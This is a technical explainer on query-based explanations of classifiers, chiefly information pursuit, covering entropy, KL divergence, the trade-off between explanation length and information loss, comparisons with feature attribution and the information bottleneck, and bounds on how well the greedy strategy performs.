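# Explaining a classifier's decision with the fewest queries: explanation length against lost information

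## What a query-based explanation is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks. These are black boxes, meaning that a person can read all of a network's parameters and still not know why it gave a photograph its label. A query-based explanation consists of a few plain questions about the input and their answers, which together predict the label almost as well as the whole input does. The explanation is kept short because few people would read the answers to three hundred questions, though those would predict the label too.

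### The bird example

*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a public collection of photographs of 200 bird species, which comes with 312 yes/no attributes, such as whether the bird has a yellow belly. The program received a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher and asked about one attribute at a time. After five questions it had established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but not a yellow throat or yellow upperparts. Four species still fitted. The sixth question eliminated two of them, which have black breasts, and the seventh separated the flycatcher, whose back is buff, from the Tropical Kingbird, whose back is greyish. After nine questions the program gave the right species a probability of 99 per cent.

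Each of these questions is a *query*, a function of the input with a meaning that a person can understand. Its value for a particular input is the *answer*. In the bird example every answer is yes or no, but an answer can also be the pixel values in a small image patch. An explanation can use only queries from a fixed *query set*, which the user chooses in advance to suit the task. A birdwatcher would want queries about attributes of birds, a doctor would want queries about symptoms, and someone sorting newspaper headlines might accept queries about whether particular words appear.

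A *strategy* is a rule that picks the next query based on the answers so far and decides when to stop. The first query is the same for every input because there are no answers yet, but later queries can differ between photographs. The queries asked before stopping, with their answers, form the explanation. The number of queries is the *explanation length*, which is nine for the flycatcher. The procedure is like following one branch of a decision tree, except that in practice the program works out only that branch and never builds the rest of the tree.

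The query set should be what Chattopadhyay and colleagues call sufficient, meaning that if two inputs give identical answers to every query, they also have the same probability for each label. People must also be able to understand the queries, which no theorem can guarantee. The same paper shows a decision tree whose branching questions a neural network had learnt from the bird photographs. A reader can compare the pictures that went left at the first branch with those that went right and still have no idea what the question was.

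In the bird example, a second neural network, trained on human annotations, answers the queries about a new photograph. Those annotations were noisy, so the researchers settled them by majority vote within each species: if more than half of a species' pictures had the label "black wings", every picture of that species got it. This seems to us an important qualification, because a network trained this way may give answers typical of the species it partly recognises, whatever the photograph shows. A reader can inspect how the answers lead to the prediction, but not how the network gets the answers from the pixels. *Information Pursuit*, the project page for this line of work, mentions cases in which the answers are recorded features of the data, which avoids this problem.

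### Two ambiguities: "query" and "output"

In this report, a *query* is a question about the input, and a *model call* is one run of the model on an input to see its output. In much of machine learning, "querying a model" means making a model call. Some explanation methods make many model calls on copies of the input with parts blanked out or changed, to find out which parts matter. Each query makes the explanation longer and takes more of the reader's attention. Model calls take computing time, but the reader never sees them. A three-query explanation could take thousands of model calls to find.

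The second ambiguity is whether the answers should predict the true label, meaning the bird's actual species, or the classifier's output, right or wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a swimming penguin "fish". Answers that lead to "bird" predict the true label but don't explain the classifier's decision. To explain it, the answers must make "fish" the expected output, perhaps by reporting a streamlined body and water all around.

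The 2022 experiments target the true label, and *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines its target through the ground-truth distribution of labels. Each paper builds a new predictor rather than explaining an existing black box. The predictor sees only the answers to the queries, so the chain of answers is by construction a complete account of its decision. Researchers call such a model *interpretable by design*, in contrast to *post-hoc* methods, which explain an existing model without changing it. The mathematics is the same whether the target is the true label or a classifier's output, but it is simpler for a deterministic classifier because the full input determines the output. The true label can remain uncertain even when every pixel is known, as with a blurred photograph that could show either of two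 similar species.

### Measuring answers in bits

Comparing strategies requires a measure of how much an answer helps, which information theory provides. As an example, suppose a toy classifier outputs "bird" for half of all pictures, "fish" for a quarter, and "cat" and "dog" for an eighth each. The query set has three yes/no queries, about feathers, scales and retractable claws. Assume that the classifier makes no mistakes and that its output always determines the answers to these queries.

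| Output | Probability | log₂(1/p), in bits | Feathers | Scales | Retractable claws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1/2 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| fish | 1/4 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| dog | 1/8 | 3 | no | no | no |

The third column measures surprise. Scarlett's (2025) university lecture notes, *CS5275 Lecture 8*, start from a few natural requirements, including that an event that is certain to happen carries no information and that the information from two independent events adds up. Only a logarithm of 1/p, where p is the event's probability, meets them all. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and an event with probability one half carries one bit.

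**Entropy** is the average surprise, or the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone has asked anything:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y)) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits.

Four outputs have an entropy of at most 2 bits, which they reach when all four are equally likely. The toy classifier's entropy is lower because "bird" is more likely than the other outputs.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once an answer A is known:

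H(Y | A) = Σ p(a) · H(Y | A = a).

Half the time, the answer to the feathers query is yes, so the output must be "bird" and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, the answer is no, which leaves "fish" with probability 1/2 and "cat" and "dog" with 1/4 each, an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average is ½·0 + ½·1.5 = 0.75 bits. The averaging matters because a particular answer can increase uncertainty. If a classifier outputs "healthy" for 99 patients in 100, one alarming symptom can lower the probability of that output to about 1/2. Scarlett's notes give a similar example and prove that average uncertainty never increases.

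**Mutual information** is the difference between the two quantities, which makes it the expected gain from asking:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

So the feathers query has an expected gain of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no query. Because mutual information is symmetric and the output fixes every answer in this example, each query's expected gain equals the entropy of its answer, which depends only on how often the answer is yes. The gain is about 0.81 bits for scales (yes a quarter of the time) and about 0.54 bits for retractable claws (yes an eighth of the time). *Information pursuit*, the greedy strategy of always choosing the query with the largest expected gain, therefore begins with feathers.

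The gains change as answers come in. After a "no" to feathers, "fish" accounts for half of the remaining probability, so the gain from the scales query rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, and the gain from the claws query rises from 0.54 to 0.81. The gain given the answers so far is called *conditional* mutual information, and information pursuit recomputes it at every step. Unreliable answers reduce it. If the feathers answer were wrong one time in ten, at random, the query's gain would drop from 1 bit to about 0.53, so when a network supplies the answers, as in the bird example, its accuracy can matter a good deal.

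**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outputs:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

For explanations, P is the distribution given the whole input and Q is the distribution given only the answers. If the picture shows a cat and we stop after the "no" to feathers, the whole picture gives "cat" probability 1 and the answer gives it 1/4, so the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A dog picture also gives 2 bits, a fish picture gives 1 bit, and a bird picture gives 0 because the first answer already identifies a bird. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, but it is not a true distance because swapping P and Q can change it. In the cat example, the swapped divergence is infinite because Q gives positive probability to outputs that have probability 0 under P.

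Weighted by how often each output occurs, the four divergences average ¼·1 + ⅛·2 + ⅛·2 = 0.75 bits, the same as the conditional entropy above. This average is the *information loss*, the information about the output that the full input carries and the answers do not. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove the general version, in which any uncertainty that remains even with the full input is first subtracted from the conditional entropy. Their optimisation problem is to find the strategy with the smallest average explanation length among those whose information loss is at most a chosen amount ε. An average can hide large differences between inputs. In the toy example, the 0.75-bit average includes no loss for half the pictures and a loss of 2 bits for every cat and dog.

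### Feature attribution, the main alternative

Most work on explaining classifiers instead uses *feature attribution*, which gives every input feature, such as every pixel, a score for its contribution to the output. Three of these methods appear repeatedly in comparisons with query chains.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, runs the classifier on many altered copies of one input and fits a linear model that approximates the classifier's outputs near that input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

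SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so practical versions estimate the average from predictions on randomly sampled subsets.

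Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input. It scores each feature by multiplying this average slope by the feature's change from baseline to input. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

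Post-hoc scores are attractive in practice because they leave the model and its accuracy unchanged, as Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal say in *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a set of tutorial slides. The three also hold, as other critics do, that the scores can misrepresent the model. Post-hoc scores also take a different form from a query chain. For a dog picture in the toy example, the query chain is "no feathers, no scales, no retractable claws", and it ends there because nothing is left to find out. An attribution method might give high scores to pixels around the snout and lower scores to thousands of others. It has no built-in stopping point, so the reader has to decide how many of the top pixels to consider, with no assurance that those pixels alone would have been enough to predict "dog".

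### From tracking roads to explaining decisions

Information pursuit is older than any of these attribution methods. Jedynak and Rozé (1995) first used it to follow roads in satellite images, in *Tracking Roads in Satellite Images by Playing Twenty Questions*. *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images* (Geman and Jedynak, 1996) set out the approach under the name "active testing". The tests were small filters that respond to short stretches of road. At each step, the program chose the test expected to remove the most uncertainty about the road's position, given the earlier results. It tracked highways in southern France for distances of about a hundred kilometres without human help, once it had a starting point and a direction.

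The motive was to save computation, because a program that chooses well where to look next can skip most of the image. In *Active Testing for Face Detection and Localization*, Sznitman and Jedynak (2010) sought the same saving in face detection and report exponential gains over methods that scan every position. Branson and colleagues (2014) came somewhat closer to explanation with a system that identified a bird's species by asking a human user about its attributes. However, the answers came from the user, and the aim was still to name the bird.

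In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed that the list of questions and answers, until then a by-product of an efficient search, could be the explanation of the result. Earlier versions had assumed, to keep the calculations manageable, that the answers are independent of one another once the label is known. This is often false. For example, among photographs of a single bird species, poor light affects several colour answers at once. The 2022 version avoids this assumption by using a generative model, a neural network that learns how answers and labels occur together, and allowing for hidden common causes such as lighting. The 2023 version drops the generative model and trains a network to pick the most informative query directly. *IP-CRR* (2025) applied that version to chest radiology reports.

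## Theory: the trade-off between length and lost information

A strategy that is allowed to lose a little information about the output can stop earlier than one that must keep all of it. Each permitted loss ε has a minimum average explanation length, and plotting this length against ε gives a trade-off curve. The curve depends on the classifier, the query set and how often each kind of input occurs.

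### The optimisation problem

Let X be a random input and Y the output. For each input, a strategy produces an explanation S of length |S|. Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the strategy that solves

minimise E|S| subject to E[ D( p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | S) ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs and D is the KL divergence. A strategy that meets the constraint is *ε-sufficient*. The distribution p(Y | S) describes the outputs of all the inputs that would have received the same explanation. If the strategy for the toy classifier stops after a "no" to feathers, those inputs are all the fish, cats and dogs. The prediction is the most probable output under p(Y | S), here "fish".

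The general problem allows other measures of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation, but KL divergence is the one that lets the constraint be written in terms of information gains. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) states the problem directly with KL divergence and calls the average explanation length "semantic entropy".

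### From divergence to information gains

The derivation takes four steps. First, write out the average divergence:

E[D] = E[ log₂( p(Y | X) / p(Y | S) ) ].

Second, multiply the fraction by p(Y)/p(Y), which equals 1, and split the logarithm:

E[D] = E[ log₂( p(Y | X) / p(Y) ) ] − E[ log₂( p(Y | S) / p(Y) ) ].

Third, recognise both terms. Each is an average fall in surprise about Y, and so a mutual information:

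E[D] = I(X; Y) − I(S; Y) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | X).

The average divergence is therefore exactly the information loss.

The fourth step splits I(S; Y) into contributions from single queries. Let S₁ be the explanation after one query, S₂ after two, and so on up to S_τ, where τ is the length of the longest explanation that the strategy ever gives. For an input where the strategy stops early, the explanation simply stays the same from then on. Then

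I(S; Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y | S₁)] + [H(Y | S₁) − H(Y | S₂)] + … + [H(Y | S_τ₋₁) − H(Y | S_τ)].

All the terms in the middle cancel, so the sum is correct. Each bracket is the expected gain from one more answer, given the answers before it, or I(Y; S_k | S_k₋₁). The constraint becomes

Σ I(Y; S_k | S_k₋₁) ≥ I(X; Y) − ε.

This is Proposition 1 of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In the toy example, the feathers query contributes 1 bit. The scales query follows only a "no", which happens for half the pictures. Its answer then gives 1 bit, so it contributes 0.5 bits on average. The claws query comes up for a quarter of the pictures and contributes 0.25 bits. The total is 1.75 bits, which is all the information available.

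The same proposition gives the mirror problem, in which the user sets a query budget γ and asks for as much information as it will buy:

maximise Σ I(Y; S_k | S_k₋₁) subject to E|S| ≤ γ.

Someone who knows how faithful the explanation must be would set ε, and someone who knows how long an explanation a reader will tolerate would set γ. Both problems involve the same trade-off between length and lost information.

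The formulation of the problem has changed little since 2022. In *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026) still start from it and Proposition 1, but they object to the assumption that each query has one fixed answer per input. Their example is bowel cancer, where abnormal lymph nodes are a highly predictive sign. If a scan doesn't show the lymph nodes, the network that answers the queries must return yes or no anyway, and the strategy gives that answer the same weight as one based on clear evidence. The derivation above still holds when answers are random, provided that the randomness gives no information about Y beyond what X gives. However, a gain averaged over all patients can be badly wrong for an individual patient.

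### When the output comes from a deterministic black box

If the aim is to explain a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input, H(Y | X) is zero, I(X; Y) is simply H(Y), and the constraint reduces to

H(Y | S) ≤ ε.

The divergence for a single input also simplifies to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability, given the answers, of the label the classifier returned.

When Y is the true label, H(Y | X) can be positive. For example, if the full photograph leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the species on average, then with ε = 0.1 the answers may leave up to 0.4 bits. H(Y | X) can also be positive when a black box returns a probability for each label and the user wants to explain those probabilities rather than just the top label. In that case, one can treat Y as a label drawn at random according to those probabilities.

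*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) adds that the deterministic case is more common than it looks. In most training sets each image occurs only once, with one label, so within the data the label is a function of the image, even if experts would disagree about the label.

### The toy classifier's curve

Stopping the toy strategy at different points gives the following values. The last column shows how often the best guess based on the answers differs from the classifier's output.

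| Strategy | Average length | Information loss (bits) | Best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Ask about feathers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After a "no", ask about scales | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| After a second "no", ask about claws | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

The four points lie on a straight line because every extra query, averaged over inputs, removes exactly one bit. Each of the strategy's queries splits the remaining probability in half, and no yes/no question can remove more than one bit on average.

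This gives a floor for any classifier with yes/no queries. The k-th query contributes at most one bit, and only for the inputs where the strategy gets as far as asking it. Its gain is thus at most the probability of asking a k-th query. These probabilities add up to the average explanation length, so

E|S| ≥ I(X; Y) − ε.

If 200 bird species are equally common and the classifier never errs, its output has an entropy of about 7.64 bits, so identifying the species takes at least that many yes/no queries on average, whatever the strategy. The minimum is lower when each query has more possible answers. A query that reveals a patch of nine black-or-white pixels has 512 possible answers and could provide up to 9 bits, though it would rarely provide that much information about the label.

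A deterministic strategy cannot reach the points between those in the table. If ε is 0.5 bits, the shortest deterministic strategy is the one in the third row, which uses 1.5 queries on average and loses only 0.25 bits. A randomised strategy could flip a coin after each "no" to feathers and ask about scales only on heads. It would lose exactly 0.5 bits and use 1.25 queries on average.

### Curves that bend

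The answers to most real queries give less than one bit of information, and later answers often repeat part of what earlier ones revealed. Suppose another classifier outputs "bird" for half of all pictures and "not a bird" for the rest. Three queries check for feathers, a beak and wings, and each answer matches the output for 90 per cent of pictures. An answer may not match because a bird's beak is turned away from the camera, for example, or because an aeroplane has wings. Assume that the mismatches are independent given the output.

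| Strategy | Average length | Information loss (bits) | Best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One query | 1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Two queries | 2 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| Two queries, and a third if they disagree | 2.18 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| Three queries | 3 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

The first answer removes 0.53 bits, the second removes 0.21, and the third removes 0.12 if the strategy always asks a third question. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, and in the flat part a small reduction in ε can make the explanation much longer.

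A curve can also bend the other way. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention the exclusive-or problem, in which the output is "yes" exactly when the answers to two yes/no queries differ. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, either answer alone gives no information about the output, but the two together give the full bit. Asking one query of every input therefore removes no uncertainty. Flipping a coin for each input to decide whether to ask both queries or neither has the same average length and removes half a bit on average. Cases like this are difficult for any strategy that judges queries one at a time, including information pursuit.

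### From bits to decisions

Few users have a sense of whether 0.25 bits is a lot to lose. The more natural measure is how often the best guess from the answers disagrees with the classifier. A bound usually named after Hellman and Raviv connects the two:

probability of disagreement ≤ ½ · H(Y | S), with H in bits.

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit Baladová, and Chu and Chueh, with the same result.

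To prove the bound, let p be the probability of the most likely output given one explanation, so the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. Merging all the other outputs into one cannot raise the entropy, and if p is at least 1/2, the resulting yes/no event has entropy at least 2(1 − p). If p is below 1/2, every output has a surprise of at least log₂(1/p), so the entropy is also at least log₂(1/p), which exceeds 2(1 − p). Averaging over explanations gives the bound.

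Half the remaining entropy is 0.875, 0.375, 0.125 and 0 for the four rows of the toy table, and the actual errors are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The bound is exact in the third row because the only uncertainty left there is an even choice between "cat" and "dog". It becomes loose when there is more uncertainty. In the first row the bound is 0.875, but always guessing "bird" is wrong only half the time.

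Above one bit, another bound does better. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, derive

probability of disagreement ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y | S)).

For 200 equally likely species and no answers, the Hellman–Raviv bound on the error probability is 3.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The Santhi–Vardy bound is 0.995, the exact error of a blind guess. The two bounds are equal at one bit of remaining entropy, and below that the Hellman–Raviv bound is tighter. Explanations are mostly of interest below one bit, so the Hellman–Raviv bound is usually the better choice.

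To guarantee 99 per cent agreement with a deterministic classifier, then, it is enough to set ε to 0.02 bits. This may be stricter than necessary. Fano's inequality works in the opposite direction and limits the entropy that can remain when the error rate is e and there are M possible outputs:

H(Y | S) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. With 200 species and an error rate of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.16 bits. A strategy that loses more than 0.16 bits must disagree with the classifier more than 1 per cent of the time, and one that loses at most 0.02 bits can't. In between, the loss alone doesn't settle the matter.

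The second table shows why. The second answer reduces the loss from 0.47 to 0.26 bits but leaves the error at 10 per cent. If the two answers agree, the guess stays the same, and if they disagree, the guess is right half the time. The second answer therefore helps identify which guesses are reliable, without making them more accurate overall.

When Y is the true label, the bound applies to the sum of the information loss and the uncertainty about Y that remains given the full input. A small ε then guarantees only that the query answers predict the label nearly as well as the full input does, and the full input may itself predict it poorly.

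### What an average can hide

An average loss can fall very unevenly on different inputs, as the toy classifier showed, and rare outputs make this much worse. Suppose a classifier flags one scan in a thousand as a tumour. The entropy of its output is only about 0.011 bits, so with ε = 0.02 the shortest ε-sufficient explanation is the empty one. It makes no queries, predicts "no tumour" for everyone and agrees with the classifier 99.9 per cent of the time. For each flagged scan, however, the divergence is about 10 bits. This seems to be a serious weakness of the average constraint in medicine, where the rare output is often the one that needs explaining.

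A stricter version requires the divergence to be at most ε for every input. It implies the average constraint and can require more queries. With ε = 1 bit, the average version lets the toy strategy stop after the feathers query. The strict version requires 1.5 queries on average, because stopping after feathers would lose 2 bits for each cat or dog. Chattopadhyay and colleagues target the strict version when deciding when to stop, because their program handles one input at a time, without access to the average over the others.

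A query budget raises a similar issue. The mirror problem limits the average number of queries, so a strategy can use fewer on easy inputs and more on hard ones, whereas a fixed cap sets the same maximum for every input. In the toy example, an average budget of two queries loses no information, since the full strategy averages only 1.75. A cap of two loses 0.25 bits because cats and dogs need three queries. In the bird-or-not example, always asking three queries gives the same decisions as asking 2.18 on average.

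Both kinds of limit are used in practice. Kolek and colleagues describe stopping either once the remaining entropy falls below a threshold, which lets the length vary, or after a fixed number of queries. A fixed cap is appropriate if the explanation has to fit on a form, or if a reader gives up after ten answers regardless of the case. However, seven yes/no queries have at most 128 possible combinations of answers, so a cap of seven can't identify every one of 200 species, however rare some of them are.

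### Why the next query may depend only on earlier answers

The problem is restricted to *sequential* strategies, which choose each query based on the answers so far. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose this restriction because it makes the explanations *prefix-free*, meaning that no complete explanation is the beginning of another. The term comes from coding theory, where it describes codes whose words a receiver can separate without markers between them.

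The toy classifier shows what goes wrong otherwise. Imagine a program that sees the whole picture and then picks which answers to show:

- For a bird it shows "feathers".
- For a fish it shows "no feathers, scales".
- For a cat it shows "no feathers, no scales, retractable claws".
- For a dog it shows only "no feathers".

A reader who knows these habits can identify every output from an average of 1.5 queries, even though the floor is 1.75. The stopping point supplies the missing quarter of a bit. "No feathers" is equally true of fish, cats and dogs, so it doesn't support the conclusion "dog", and the reader can identify a dog only because the program stopped there. This is *selection leakage*, in which the choice of what to show reveals the decision.

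A sequential strategy doesn't allow this kind of cheating. If it stops after "no feathers" for a dog, it also stops there for every fish and cat. The coin flips mentioned earlier don't allow it either, because their outcomes don't depend on the picture and so give no information about it.

### The information bottleneck

Trading the length of a description against what it preserves is an old subject, and a reader who knows information theory may wonder what queries add to it. The closest relative is the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. It looks for a summary T of the input that solves

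maximise I(Y; T) subject to I(X; T) ≤ r.

This resembles the mirror problem, with a limit of r bits of information about the input instead of γ queries. But the summary T can be any function of the input, with or without added randomness. For instance, *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) trains a neural network to produce T, and the objective doesn't require T to be readable by a person.

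Kolchinsky and colleagues work out what this freedom implies for a deterministic classifier. A summary can't carry more information about Y than it carries about X, nor more than H(Y). The best curve therefore gains one bit about Y for each bit about X until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. Reporting the classifier's output reaches the point where the curve flattens. Any point on the slope is just as easy to reach by reporting the output for a randomly chosen fraction of inputs and a blank for the others. These summaries are optimal by the bottleneck's standard but worthless as explanations, because they only repeat the classifier's output or leave it blank.

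Restricting the query set is meant to exclude such summaries, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. "Does the classifier output 'dog'?" is also a function of the input, and including it in the query set would produce very short, empty explanations. The toy example comes close to this because only fish have scales and only birds have feathers, which is why its straight line matches the bottleneck's. With queries less closely tied to the label, the gap between the two curves would show how many extra queries are needed to keep explanations readable.

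Researchers rarely solve the constrained bottleneck problem directly. They usually maximise a weighted sum, I(Y; T) − β·I(X; T), and vary β to move along the curve. *InfoCons* (2025), which looks for the parts of a three-dimensional point cloud that matter to a classifier, uses a sum of this kind. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that varying β fails to trace the curve when it is straight, because the optimum is the same corner for every β strictly between 0 and 1, and all the points on the slope are equally good at β = 1. They propose a different objective that recovers the whole curve.

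The toy classifier has the same problem. Minimising the loss plus λ times the average length leads to asking everything if λ is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1, and no value of λ singles out the strategies in between. A user who wants a particular ε should impose it as a constraint.

### Rate-distortion explanations

Rate-distortion explanations are closer to feature attribution, because they select parts of a single input. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) traces the name to rate-distortion theory, the study of lossy compression. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues set out the general version in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021). Their method divides the input into components, such as pixels, and keeps at most ℓ of them. It replaces the others with random values, runs the classifier on the result and measures how much the output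 changes, for example by the squared change in the score of the predicted label. The explanation is the set of kept components that gives the smallest average change. As with the query problem, one can instead fix the permitted change and look for the fewest components.

Rate-distortion explanations differ from query-based ones in several ways. Each is optimized for one input, so no average over inputs can hide a bad case. The components are pixels, or coefficients that describe an image or a sound as a sum of simple waves, and a single component usually means nothing to a reader. The method also has access to the whole input before selecting what to keep, so the explanations needn't be prefix-free and selection leakage is possible.

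The result also depends on what replaces the discarded components. Random noise may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output for it may be arbitrary. Kolek and colleagues recommend filling the gaps with a generative model that produces realistic pictures, though they acknowledge that building one is hard. The query problem does not require choosing a replacement, because p(Y | S) is defined over real inputs with the same answers. However, estimating p(Y | S) requires a model of which answers and outputs occur together, so much of the difficulty remains.

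Neither problem has an efficient exact solution in general. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) introduced the rate-distortion method and shows that its problem is hard even to approximate in the worst case. Kolek and colleagues therefore give each component a weight between 0 and 1, so that it can be partly kept, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the query problem is NP-complete, so they use information pursuit instead.

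## Theory: how close the greedy strategy comes to the shortest explanation

Information pursuit picks each query only for its immediate gain, so its explanations can be longer than the best strategy's. The difference in length depends mainly on which queries are available and how their answers relate to one another.

### Why the exact problem is intractable

Finding the best strategy by comparing all of them is possible in principle but impractical, because there are too many. With 312 bird attributes, there are 312 choices for the first query, 311 for the second after each of the two possible answers, and 310 for the third after each of the four possible pairs of answers. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ strategies that are only three queries long.

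Cleverer methods don't have to list every strategy, but there is good reason to think that they all take too long on some large problems. In 1976 Hyafil and Rivest proved that constructing an optimal binary decision tree, one that identifies an unknown object with the fewest yes/no tests on average, is *NP-complete*. Checking whether a given tree meets a target length is easy, but an efficient way to find such a tree would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Their task is the special case of the explanation problem with a deterministic classifier and ε = 0.

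Finding an explanation close to the shortest is also hard. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a proof that, with n possible objects, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average length within a factor of the optimum that grows more slowly than log n. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a quick method may still do well on the query sets that people actually use.

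### Information pursuit, step by step

For one input, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the probability of each output before any answers.
2. For every query not yet asked, compute the expected information gain about the output, given the answers so far.
3. Ask the query with the largest gain, breaking ties arbitrarily.
4. Use the answer to update the probability of each output by Bayes' rule.
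5. If the stopping rule is met, return the most probable output. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In symbols, the next query is

q_k+1 = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y | S_k = s_k),

where s_k stands for the k answers that this particular input has given.

Standard methods for learning decision trees use the same criterion, but they build the whole tree and estimate the gains by counting training examples. After 13 even splits, a training set of 10,000 has about one example left on each branch, which is too few to estimate a gain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore compute the gains from a learnt probability model. Computing only one branch also saves work, since a chain of 20 queries takes 20 choices, while a full tree of that depth has over a million branches.

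### When every yes/no question about the output is available

The most favourable query set contains every possible yes/no question about the output, such as "is it a cat or a dog?". For a deterministic classifier, Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that information pursuit, run until the output is certain, then satisfies

H(Y) ≤ E|S| ≤ H(Y) + 1.

The lower limit is the one from the previous section, which applies to every strategy. The greedy strategy therefore uses at most one more query on average than the best possible strategy. For 200 equally common species, its explanations average between 7.64 and 8.64 queries.

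To derive the upper limit, we again use the fact that each query's gain is the entropy of its answer, as in the toy example. Information pursuit therefore always splits the remaining probability as evenly as it can.

Now suppose that two outputs, y and z, both still fit after m − 1 answers. Let a be the total probability of the outputs that fitted before one of those answers, and b the total afterwards. The query set also contained the same question with z moved to the other side, which would have left b − p(z). Information pursuit didn't choose it, so b must be at least as close to a/2 as b − p(z) is. Rearranging gives

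b − p(z) ≤ ½ · (a − p(z)).

If we leave z out of the count, each answer at least halves the remaining probability. Output y is part of what remains after m − 1 answers, so p(y) is less than 1/2^(m−1). (The 2022 paper treats this step as intuitively clear.) An input with output y therefore gets an m-th query only if m is less than 1 + log₂(1/p(y)), so its explanation length is less than one plus its surprise, log₂(1/p(y)). Averaged over outputs, the explanation length is less than H(Y) + 1.

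This result has little direct use for explanations, because a query set this rich includes "is the output 'dog'?", which explains nothing. Readable query sets lack most of the questions that the proof relies on. For example, a player in Twenty Questions can ask whether a famous person is a writer or is French, but no simple attribute picks out an arbitrary list of people.

### When some query always splits the cases fairly evenly

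With a restricted query set, the greedy strategy can do very badly. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 construction by Loveland in which the greedy strategy needs at least M/16 times as many queries as the best strategy, where M is the number of outputs. For 200 outputs, that is at least 12.5 times as many. Even so, the greedy strategy is popular and usually works well.

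Their explanation is that practical query sets contain a mixture of broad and narrow queries, so there is nearly always one whose answer is hard to predict. They call a query set *δ-unpredictable* if, at every step until the output is known, the query that information pursuit picks satisfies

| P(answer is yes | answers so far) − ½ | ≤ δ.

With δ = 0 every split is even, and with δ = ½ the condition excludes nothing. If the output fixes every answer and the answers together fix the output, then

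E|S| ≤ H(Y) / h(½ + δ),

where h is again the entropy of a yes/no event. The proof is short. Every query that the strategy asks brings at least h(½ + δ) bits, and the whole chain can't bring more than H(Y) bits on average.

If δ = 0.3, the probability of a "yes" is always between 0.2 and 0.8, so each answer gives at least h(0.8) = 0.72 bits. The average length is therefore at most 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39 times the entropy. For 200 equally common species, the average is at most 10.6 queries, and the lowest any strategy could achieve is 7.64.

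Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured δ on the bird attributes and on a similar collection of 50 kinds of animal:

| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 50 |
| Queries available | 312 | 85 |
| Entropy of the output (bits) | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| Measured δ | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average length with information pursuit | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Bound from 2024 | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Loveland's bound (1985) | 17.44 | 12.69 |
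| Dasgupta's bound (2004) | 161.86 | 88.31 |

Dasgupta's bound is so loose because it assumes nothing about the query set. Information pursuit came within 2 per cent of the lower bound on explanation length on both collections, so no other strategy could have produced much shorter explanations. But the answers came from annotations that were the same for every image of a species or kind of animal, and no network had to predict them from photographs. The experiment therefore shows that the greedy order of queries is good when the answers are perfect.

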